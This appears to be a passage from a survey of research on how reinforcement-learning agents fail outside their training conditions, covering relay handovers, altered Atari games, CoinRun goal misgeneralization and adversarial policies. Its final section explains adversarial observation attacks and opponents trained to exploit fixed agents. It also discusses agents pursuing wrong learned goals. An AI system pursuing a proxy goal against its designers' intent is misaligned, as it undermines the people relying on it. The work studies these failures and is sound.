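The relay test in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) puts an agent in a quite different state all at once, rather than disturbing it slightly at every step as sticky actions do. One trained agent controls a simulated robot for part of an episode, then another agent, trained separately on the same task, takes over. The second agent fails if the simulator ends the episode early, usually because the robot has fallen.

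Lan and colleagues trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four robots. They took the handover points from each agent's most successful runs, so that at least one agent could always carry on from there, and checked this by letting the original agents continue. The table gives failure rates for PPO and for SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer and rewards the agent for varying its actions.

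| Robot | PPO, own run | PPO, after another PPO agent | SAC, own run | SAC, after another SAC agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant (four legs) | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The robot, task and physics stayed the same, and both agents had learned with the same algorithm. Videos of the humanoid showed that each SAC agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture, which differed between agents. An agent that took over had to move the robot from the other agent's posture into its own without falling. The four-legged robot is hard to tip over, and its agents rarely failed.

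The relay results are strong evidence that agents are fragile in a complex task. Suau and colleagues count these failures as a simple form of policy confounding, which is possible, but the results are only weak evidence that a false cue causes them. Lan and colleagues plotted the states that six humanoid agents visited and found almost no overlap, so an agent might fall simply because it had never practised from another agent's posture. The T-Maze test gave clearer evidence of the cause, because swapping the signal showed which piece of information the agent had stopped using.

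SAC's results with the humanoid limit what one can conclude from DQN's success in the grid worlds. SAC also has a replay buffer, yet it failed more than a third of the time. A buffer can hold a representative sample of what might happen in a small maze, but its stored experience covers only a small part of what a humanoid can do.

Lan and colleagues had more success by changing where episodes begin. Their method, Self-Trajectory Augmentation, starts some training episodes from states that the agent visited earlier in training. It chooses states that once led to good results but from which the agent now expects a low return. When the stranger was another SAC agent, this cut the SAC failure rate with the humanoid from 38.0% to 5.8% without lowering the agents' normal return. Starting from the states of 16 other trained agents reduced the failure rate only to 13.2%, and using the states of a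 single other agent raised it to 55.7%, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent's style.

### Tests beyond small grids

Suau and colleagues tested their theory only in small grid worlds built to show the effect, and left open how often it occurs in realistic settings. Later work has studied parts of the theory in larger environments.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, describe a cross-shaped grid in which the agent's usual route can make background colour a false cue. The agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre, and each of the four training versions has a different starting arm and background colour. An agent that always goes straight to the centre sees each colour with only one correct action, so it can choose its actions by colour. If it first visited the other arms, it would see the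 same colour with all four actions, and the correlation would disappear.

The Explore-Go method therefore begins each training episode with pure exploration, then has the agent solve the task from wherever it ended up. It improved performance on unseen versions of several tasks, including simulated robots and the first-person game VizDoom. This supports the idea that a wider range of states helps in larger environments too, but the improvement could have other causes, because exploration also gives the agent more varied practice.

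A habit can also spoil what an agent learns next. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, give an example in which an agent usually reaches state $s_2$ but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ reaches $s_3$. Its current routine earns almost the same in both, so it has learned to treat them as one state. It then finds that a different action sometimes earns 2 and adopts that action in both. The action earns 2 in $s_2$ but loses $2/\varepsilon$ in $s_3$, so, leaving discounting aside, its average reward is

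$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 2 - \varepsilon\cdot\frac{2}{\varepsilon} = -2\varepsilon$$

The agent is worse off than before, even though the new action is better in the state it usually reaches. Delgrange and colleagues address this by limiting how much a single update can change the probability of any action. Their algorithm matched or exceeded PPO on a set of 57 Atari games. The comparison used ordinary game scores, which do not measure how the agents behave when something forces them off their usual trajectories.

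*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) describes the nearest equivalent of the relay test for language models. Li and Goyal interrupted a model's written reasoning on a problem it could solve and inserted part of its reasoning from a different problem. The model then had to continue and answer the original question. On mathematics problems that all 15 models had solved in every one of eight attempts, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. Skill at ordinary problems predicted recovery poorly. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the highest mathematics score, recovered 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%.

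Like the humanoid agents, these models often failed to continue from a point their own behaviour would not have led to. However, the experiment does not identify a cue that the models' habits had made misleading, and inserting a passage about another problem is a stranger disruption than sliding an agent across a maze. In Li and Goyal's controlled comparisons, training on worked examples eventually stopped improving recovery, but further reinforcement learning still improved it substantially. Training a model on its own attempts therefore does not always make it more dependent on its usual trajectories.

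## What happens when a familiar game is changed slightly?

The experiments with ice in the T-Maze and the relay between robots tested agents by moving them off their usual route. Researchers have also changed the games, first by replacing whole levels and later by altering single objects.

### Memorised levels and misleading backgrounds

Early experiments tested whether agents could play new levels of a game they had mastered. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) found that agents that earned the best possible reward on a fixed set of training mazes could perform very differently on new mazes. The usual ways of adding randomness did not reliably prevent or even reveal the problem. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates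 the levels. Its agents trained on between 100 and 16,000 levels and were then tested on new ones. Those trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on the new levels than on the training levels, and a gap remained even at 16,000.

Such a gap means that the agent learned something specific to its training levels. The gap alone isn't enough to identify what the agent learned, because new levels differ from the old ones in layout, difficulty and appearance at once. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied appearance alone in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They began with the game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earned reward for moving right. The agent trained on 47 levels and then played 11 others. Saliency maps showed that it attended closely to the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen.

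Because the maps alone would be weak evidence, Song and colleagues trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It still reached the target of 5,000 points on the training levels. The game is deterministic enough for the time to indicate where Sonic is, much as the clock did for an agent with fixed habits in one of Suau's grids. They then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. Average reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. With a standard deviation of about 40 between runs, these gains are real but modest. Clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as Sonic advances, also stood out in the maps, so the agents may have relied on these cues instead when the scoreboard was hidden.

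Song and colleagues call the problem observational overfitting. In their formal version, every level has the same underlying states, rules and rewards, and only the picture differs. In a level with parameter $\theta$, the agent sees

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here $f$ draws what looks the same in every level (such as the characters), $g_\theta$ draws what varies (such as the background), and $h$ combines the two. Since the task never changes, greater difficulty cannot explain a lower score on a new level.

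They worked this out for a standard problem in control theory, the linear quadratic regulator, where the best action is a fixed linear function of the state, $Ps$. The agent receives two encodings of the state, $W_c s$, which is the same in all levels, and $W_\theta s$, which is different in each. Both encodings preserve all the information in $s$, and multiplying by the transpose recovers it. With a single training level, the policy

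$$a = \alpha P\,W_c^{\top}(W_c s) + (1-\alpha)\,P\,W_\theta^{\top}(W_\theta s)$$

gives exactly $Ps$ for any value of $\alpha$, so training reward cannot favour one value over another. In a new level the last factor becomes $W_{\theta'}s$, which $W_\theta^{\top}$ no longer decodes, and only the policy with $\alpha = 1$ still acts correctly. Song and colleagues prove for a one-step version that gradient descent from a random start cannot remove the level-specific part. In their experiments the loss on new levels grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. Adding layers to the policy reduced the loss, although extra linear layers do not allow a linear policy to represent anything new. This is underspecification again, in a case simple enough to write down the competing policies.

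Richer images give an agent more of these inputs. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Amy Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that deep agents overfitted more noticeably when their observations came from natural images.

### Editing a game's memory

Atari games were harder to vary, because their source code is not openly available. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues changed the games by editing the console's working memory during play. Earlier projects had worked out which memory cells hold each object's position, colour or visibility. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing a zero into each cell turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and writing the same number into all of them makes the cars drive in step.

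Researchers make some edits once, when a game starts, for example to load a different maze. They have to repeat others at every step because the game keeps overwriting them with its own values. The choice of memory cell also matters. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, but a change to one of them has no effect, and the program soon overwrites it.

The method can change only what is stored in memory. The ladders in Kangaroo, for example, are not stored there, so it could not move them. Many of the edits switch something off, such as the monkeys that attack the player, which made the toolkit well suited to producing easier games.

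### Why an easier game is a better test

If an agent does worse on a harder game, the difficulty may be the whole explanation. Blüml and colleagues therefore concentrated on simplifications. Suppose $\pi^*$ is a policy that plays the game as intended, and a change makes the game no harder for it:

$$J_{\text{changed}}(\pi^*) \ge J_{\text{original}}(\pi^*)$$

If the agent's own score falls, its policy must differ from $\pi^*$ in some way that the original game did not penalise.

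In one version of Freeway, for example, the cars are visible but do not move, so any agent can cross safely, according to Delfosse and colleagues. A policy that walks on whenever the way is clear would score at least as well as in the normal game. PPO agents trained on the normal game scored about 31 there and about 8 with the cars stopped, a loss of roughly three quarters.

In Space Invaders, the player shoots at rows of descending aliens from behind shields. One variation moves the shields by a few pixels. A person would hardly notice, and the game isn't meaningfully harder for a player who looks where the shields are. But an agent that has memorized where to stand and when to fire could hit the shields instead of the aliens.

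The 2024 paper *HackAtari* reports scores for PPO agents and people on several games. Delfosse and colleagues averaged the PPO scores over three training runs and the human scores over at least three people, who practised on the original game first. They also report scores for PPO agents that trained on the changed game from the start.

| Change | PPO, original game | PPO, changed game | PPO trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
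|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway, cars all at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
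| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

PPO's score fell with every change, but people's scores fell only in Boxing, where losing an arm is plainly a handicap. In Frostbite, people's scores rose sixfold once the ice stopped moving, while the agents' scores fell slightly. The agents' 80% drop in Ms. Pac-Man suggests that they were following a remembered route instead of navigating. Delfosse and colleagues interpret it this way too, and the early maze experiments had similar results.

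### The larger study

In 2025, Blüml and colleagues extended the tests to 17 games and to the six algorithms whose Pong results appeared earlier. Their full list has 32 variations, although the paper also gives the number as 30. The study is still a preprint, which they presented at two workshops, and by January 2026 they had not posted a revised version that resolves the discrepancy.

IMPALA, the algorithm that had coped with the lazy Pong opponent, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of 15 simplified games. It still stayed above expert level on average over the variations, which is possible because its agents started so high on some games. An agent that plays at four times expert level can lose half its score and still play at twice expert level.

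Agents built from decision trees over lists of objects, like the SCoBots, lost about 20% overall. Such an agent receives the positions of the cars in Freeway as numbers, so repainting a car doesn't change its input. The remaining loss must have a cause other than unfamiliar pixels, such as a rule that relates the wrong objects to each other. The object lists may not explain the whole improvement over the pixel-based agents, since a small decision tree can also store fewer special cases than a large network.

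People improved on 13 of 15 games.

### Does a lower score reveal a shortcut?

Blüml and colleagues conclude from these drops that agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but the scores alone are not enough to show this. The researchers judge whether a game has become simpler by how people score on it, and two games in the table show why this can mislead.

In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the level to rescue a young kangaroo, but can also score points by punching monkeys. In a safe version without monkeys or coconuts, people climbed to the top, but PPO agents scored zero, even those trained on it from the start. The same happened in Donkey Kong without barrels. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents had never learned to reach the end of the level because they had never received the reward for doing so. Removing the enemies also removed the points the agents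 knew how to earn. The agents had certainly missed the purpose of the game, but a score of zero can be explained without a misleading cue, because the safe version is harder for a learner that explores by trial and error.

PPO's ability to learn the changed game is therefore a useful check alongside the human scores. PPO could learn both Freeway changes in the table, as well as the changes to Frostbite, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, and people did at least as well on these five as on the original games. Agents trained on the originals still lost points on all five, so difficulty is a poor explanation for those losses.

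Unfamiliar input can explain a drop in score better than a shortcut does, as it did when researchers hid the opponent in Pong. In Freeway, making all the cars black lowered the score from 31.4 to 24.6, and either explanation would fit. Each car normally has its own colour and speed, so the agent could have learned the shortcut of judging speed from colour. Or the network could simply be reacting unpredictably to a black car in a lane where it had never seen one. Swapping the colours of two cars would be a cleaner test, because every colour would be familiar and only its link to speed would be wrong.

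The group's later work supports this objection. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote the Atari games from scratch to run on graphics processors. They call deep agents "notoriously brittle" and say that small differences in implementation prevent an agent trained in one simulator from playing directly in another. The game is the same to a human player, and no particular cue has stopped being reliable. If agents fail even then, some of the drop in performance on edited games may also have causes other than shortcut learning.

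In a Freeway variation called "stop all cars edge", which, judging by its name, leaves the cars standing at the edge, PPO's score rose from 31 to 39. When all the cars stopped in view of the agent, its score fell to about 8. The cars are motionless in both variations, so their lack of movement alone can't explain the drop, and their position seems to matter. Perhaps the agent learned to wait for a car in a certain position to pass, and waits indefinitely when it doesn't. That would be a shortcut, because a car's position predicted a collision only while cars kept moving. But the scores don't show whether the agent waited, and it may have done better with the cars at the edge because a screen with no cars near the chicken looks more like what it saw in training.

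*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a control for the effect of unfamiliar pixels. In Breakout, where the player bats a ball at a wall of bricks, it changes the colour of either the bricks or the score display and the wall above, altering a similar number of pixels in each case. If only unfamiliarity mattered, the two edits should do comparable damage, so an agent that suffers much more from one of them is using that part of the screen. The paper tests ten agents for each of four algorithms after every million training steps, so the results can also show whether a dependence persists or comes and goes.

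Anyone relying on one of these agents needs to know that it can lose most of its score when cars stop moving, whatever the cause. The cause matters for choosing a remedy. An agent that fails when it sees new colours may need only more varied images, whereas one that uses the opponent's paddle to find the ball needs games in which the paddle's position doesn't predict the ball's.

### What people bring to the comparison

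The contrast with people is the most quoted part of the study and needs the most care. According to the paper's appendix, 160 people took part and Blüml and colleagues analysed the data of 128. The main text gives 134 participants without explaining the difference. Either number is much larger than the handful of players in 2024.

Two features of the procedure favoured the human players. They always played the original game before the modified one, so practice may explain some of their improvement on 13 games. Having half of them play in the opposite order would have separated the effect of practice from that of the modification. The sample instruction screen also explained to players what had changed, whereas an agent gets no such explanation. A person who has read that the cars have stopped does not need to work it out from the game, and has an obvious reason to drop the habit of waiting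 for gaps.

People also bring a lifetime of knowledge about ladders, roads and falling objects to a new game. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this helps in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They redrew a simple platform game so that players could no longer rely on such knowledge, for example by disguising its objects. The rules stayed the same, but when people could not use some kinds of knowledge, the time they needed to finish rose from about two minutes to more than 20.

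An Atari agent starts without a person's ordinary knowledge of the world. To a network with random initial weights, a car is a patch of pixels that tends to come before a setback, and the network has no basis for treating a stationary patch as less dangerous than a moving one. The human results show how players who have that knowledge handle the changed game. This is enough to judge whether a change simplifies the game, provided practice did not hide a small increase in difficulty. It does not show that people learn better than agents from the same evidence, because the two had different evidence.

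A person playing a disguised version of Freeway, with unlabelled shapes and no instructions, might well learn a rule as narrow as PPO's. No one has reported making this comparison. It would indicate how much of the gap between people and agents on altered games comes from the learning algorithm and how much from people's prior knowledge.

### Later tests

The most extensive follow-up, *JAXtari*, comes from the same group, so it is not an independent replication. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of their rewritten games, with three runs of ten million steps for each game, and tested them on changed versions without further training. Performance again fell in most cases, and improvements were rare. Besides simplifications, the changes included altered looks, different movement and, in some cases, different rewards. Poor scores on this wider set are less informative, since an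 agent trained to collect a bonus can't be expected to know that the bonus now carries a penalty.

Delfosse and colleagues also found that agents trained from scratch on the rewritten games learned the same shortcuts, including in Kangaroo. This supports the idea that the shortcuts are not a quirk of the original emulator. The rewritten games follow the originals' rules and scoring but share none of their code, so the weakness seems to lie in what the game rewards and how PPO learns from it. To check that the two versions matched, the researchers used a language model to compare the new code with the old manuals, had people play the versions side by side, and compared learning curves from both.

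Speed may be the more useful contribution. PPO can complete 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour on one graphics processor, and in under 17 minutes when it receives a list of objects. At that speed, researchers can train new agents on every variation they test and check whether the altered game can be learned at all, as the 2024 table reports for eight changes. Because the game's code can be edited, they can also move the ladders in Kangaroo, which keeps every object on the screen and changes only where the agent has to go.

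Delfosse and colleagues describe the change in score as a proxy for whether an agent has learned the causal structure of a task. This claim is more cautious than the 2025 paper's, and the evidence supports it better. A score is an especially crude proxy when the agent still plays skilfully but heads for the wrong place, as the CoinRun agents did when the coin moved.

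## When does an agent keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal?

The standard example of a skilled agent with the wrong goal is Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, which ran past the moved coin. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) first described it in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the same paper. They trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. In training, it started each level at the left, had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earned reward only by reaching the coin at the far right. The test used new levels with the coin at a random reachable place.

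The researchers counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and a goal failure when it missed the coin but reached the end.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. However, an agent heading right will run into many coins by accident. Rohin Shah and colleagues checked for this in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible. Their agent, trained with a different algorithm, earned almost the same reward as when it could see the coin. The 41% of levels in which the 2023 agent missed the coin is therefore a poor measure of how often it had the wrong goal, since it includes levels where the agent died and leaves out those where it hit the coin by luck.

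Varying the coin's position in training reduces the problem. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels, and the agents pursued the wrong goal less often as the share rose. In the replication by Shah's group, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the level. This fits the earlier theorem on rare distinguishing levels, since a policy that ignores the coin loses more training return as such levels become more common. But the designer has to know that the coin might move. Regret-based methods search for distinguishing levels automatically, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found them more resistant to this failure than random sampling of levels.

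### Corners and keys

In a second experiment, the agent was a mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Koch and colleagues suggest that agents learn "go right" or "go to the corner" because these rules are simple to express as actions, whereas finding a coin or cheese requires the network to recognise an object.

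Their third task, Keys and Chests, has no perfect proxy. The agent collects keys in a maze, uses one key for each chest it opens, and earns reward only for the chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and every one was worth collecting, while the test had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

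This behaviour can be anything from mildly inefficient to a serious failure at the task. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, collecting spare keys for 50 steps before opening a chest reduces the value of that chest by only about 5%. But an agent that chases the inventory until time runs out loses the whole reward for every chest it has not opened.

### Distinguishing a wrong goal from incapacity

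The same agent can lose its skill, or keep it and pursue the wrong goal, depending on what changes. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order in a three-dimensional world. In training, a partner often shows it the correct order, and it learns to follow the partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles, even though its observations included its penalties. With this partner, it scored far worse than an agent acting at random.

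Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that would separate these cases by calculation. They took up an existing method that compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of positions and moves in an episode. On one explanation, an "agent" is pursuing some goal, usually choosing the best move but sometimes a random one. On the other, a "device" is responding to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. The first explanation gives the trajectory the probability

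$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau \mid R)\, d\varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a list of possible goals and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a random move. The formula averages over all the goals on the list and all values of $\varepsilon$, because the observer knows neither. A similar average over devices gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the trajectory came from an agent is

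$$p(\text{agt} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test and the agent explanation fits its trajectories better than the device explanation does.

The researchers tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where any accessible square could be the goal. A device could see only what kind of square it was facing.

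| Path in the grid | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | $p(\text{agt} \mid \tau)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a familiar route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the two middle columns means a better fit. The method classifies the second path as goal-directed and the third as not, as intended. But the researchers scripted all four paths to be clear examples, so the result shows only that the formula works on easy cases.

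The result also depends on what is on the two lists. The second path looks goal-directed because the goal's old square is on the list of possible goals. If the list contained only the true goal, the same path would look like a bad attempt to reach it. A device that could detect its own position and always headed for one square would fit the path as well as an agent does. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a sensible list of goals is hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. They did not apply it to the trained CoinRun agent.

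The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* does not use these lists, and it adds a condition. The system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would let it do the task well. The CoinRun agent would meet this condition if it began to collect moved coins after brief extra training. Shah and colleagues call this account of capability provisional. Their definition also allows several goals to fit the same behaviour. For example, "reach the end wall" and "go as far right as possible" describe the CoinRun agent equally well in any level that ends with a solid wall.

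### Colour, shape and the random seed

Koch and colleagues also ran a maze test in which the agent could not use position to identify its goal. An agent trained to reach a yellow gem consistently chose a yellow star over a red gem. The later version of the paper replaced this test with the one described earlier, in which agents trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in the later test. The agent sees an image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and in the largest mazes each square is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking the image erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. In many of the cases where the agent seemed to choose yellow over red, it may therefore have seen only the yellow object.

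Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed this flaw with their smaller mazes, described earlier. They trained more than 1,000 agents in these mazes and tested them over more than 10 million episodes. They measured skill by the number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which averaged four for a trained agent and 96 for random play. Preference was harder to measure, because an agent heading for one object may step on the other by accident. An agent offered a yellow line and an invisible object stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

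An agent may learn to detect yellow through either the red or the green colour channel, and the random seed can change which one it learns. If the agent relies on the green channel, an observer who tests it only with a red line would report that it prefers colour, while one who tests it only with a green line could report that it prefers shape.

The colour-channel explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Only one colour channel contained the goal, so they expected no misgeneralization. But the agents split about evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why. One agent trained on the yellow line preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to a yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well as colour.

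### A learned goal or a set of habits?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states the CoinRun agent's goal as a fact, writing that the agent "in fact learns" to go to the end of the level. The original researchers made a weaker claim. They adopted what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict its behaviour.

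Another reading is that the agent has only a set of habits, such as moving right and jumping at obstacles, which together look like the pursuit of a goal. The best evidence for this is a test that the researchers added in the later version. PPO trains a network with two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates the expected return. On 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases.

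If the agent's goal were to reach the place that the critic rates most highly, it should have stopped at the end wall or turned back. It kept moving right, so the more natural description of its goal, reaching the end wall, was wrong. While the wall was solid, this goal and a tendency to keep moving right produced the same behavior. The agent might still have a goal, such as getting as far right as possible, because the actor alone chooses the moves and its goal could differ from what the critic rates highly.

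Other results also resemble habits. The keys in the inventory attracted the agent although it already had them. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents reached a goal object in 38 steps on average when both objects were invisible, much faster than random play. This suggests that they had learned a search routine that worked even when they couldn't see the objects.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent whose behavior falls between two clear goals. The agent gets reward for collecting apples and can pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then played for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed, though fewer than an agent that always preferred shields to apples would have. Agents that trained in 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters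 and did not make this mistake.

The strongest support for speaking of goals comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one goal and others on two in succession. They then offered every agent each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, 100 times per pair. If an agent has coherent preferences, a single score for each object should predict its choices:

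$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

For example, an agent that chooses a cross over a ring 80% of the time, and the ring over a diamond 80% of the time, should choose the cross over the diamond about 94% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores on part of the data and predicted the rest. They correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had never had to choose between two rewarding objects.

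Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, the reverse of the earlier result, so a preference for colour is not a general property of such agents. An agent's first goal also continued to affect its choices after it had trained on a second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level $c$. If all features are equally easy to learn and the goal's present value is $v$, its colour and its shape each gain

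$$\frac{c - v}{2}$$

Suppose $c$ is 4 and all values start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. A red cross is then already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to red and 1 to cross. The agent ends with red at 3, diamond at 2 and cross at 1, so it prefers a red diamond to the red cross it was trained on last. The full model lets the agent learn some features faster than others. With 57 fitted parameters, it predicted the choices of 298 agents better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried.

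However, this model does not settle the dispute, because a sum of attractions to red and to crosses could equally describe a set of habits. Brown and Young tested one network design in one kind of maze, trained each agent with a single seed, and studied only behaviour. Their results support using preferences to predict which object an agent will approach, but they do not show that the network represents a goal and works out how to reach it.

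Whether an agent has a goal or only a habit affects what it would do when its usual behaviour stops working. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses the term "internally-represented goals" for both explicit models of reward and implicit representations that play a similar role. If we blocked the CoinRun agent's usual route, it should look for another way to the end if it had such a goal, but it might stay at the obstacle if it had only a habit of moving right. We could also look inside the network for a signal that indicates the destination, change that signal, and see whether the agent finds a sensible route to the new place. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) takes a related approach by describing how planning works inside a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

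## Why can very strong agents lose to opponents built to exploit them?

In the tests with moved coins and altered Atari games, researchers guessed which change might expose a weakness in an agent, then made that change. An attacker can instead search for whatever makes a particular agent fail. The attacker may alter what that agent (the victim) observes, or play against it under the ordinary rules.

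### Small changes to the observation

An observation attack changes many inputs by a tiny amount each. Near any one image, a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its pixels. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ and knows the weights $w_i$, it can push every pixel in the harmful direction, which moves the sum by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Atari agents often see four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. An attack can change each number slightly so that every change pushes their weighted sum in the same direction. If all the weights are about the same size, this moves the sum 168 times as far as random noise of the same strength typically would, because random changes mostly cancel out. An agent can therefore cope well with noise and still fail under a change that a person would not notice.

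*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested attacks of this kind on agents trained with three algorithms on four Atari games. All the agents were vulnerable, though those trained with DQN seemed more so. A change designed to disrupt one policy also disrupted other policies trained on the same game, so an attacker may not need access to the victim's network.

These attacks assume that someone can edit the agent's input directly, which is often unrealistic. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out that a pedestrian can affect a self-driving car's camera images only by moving around. They ask whether an opponent could do similar damage just by choosing its own actions.

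### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues used two-player games between simulated robots, including sumo wrestling, a football penalty and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The agents they attacked had trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play, meaning against earlier versions of their opponents.

A fixed victim is an easier target than one that keeps learning, because its policy $\pi_\nu$ becomes part of the environment. If $a_\alpha$ is the attacker's action and $a_\nu$ the victim's, the next state from the attacker's point of view follows

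$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \quad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

The attacker, called an adversarial policy, faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so the researchers could train it with PPO and a reward for winning. They trained it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims' training took, without access to the internals of the victims' networks.

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In sumo, where a player loses by falling, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the attacker did worse than normal opponents against the other two.

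To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues replaced its view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78% of games, up from 47%, but it beat the attacker in 99% of games. The runner had been falling because it saw the attacker's body, not because the attacker was physically in the way.

Unlike the Pong agents, the runner can do its task without seeing its opponent, so hiding the opponent removed the source of its mistakes.

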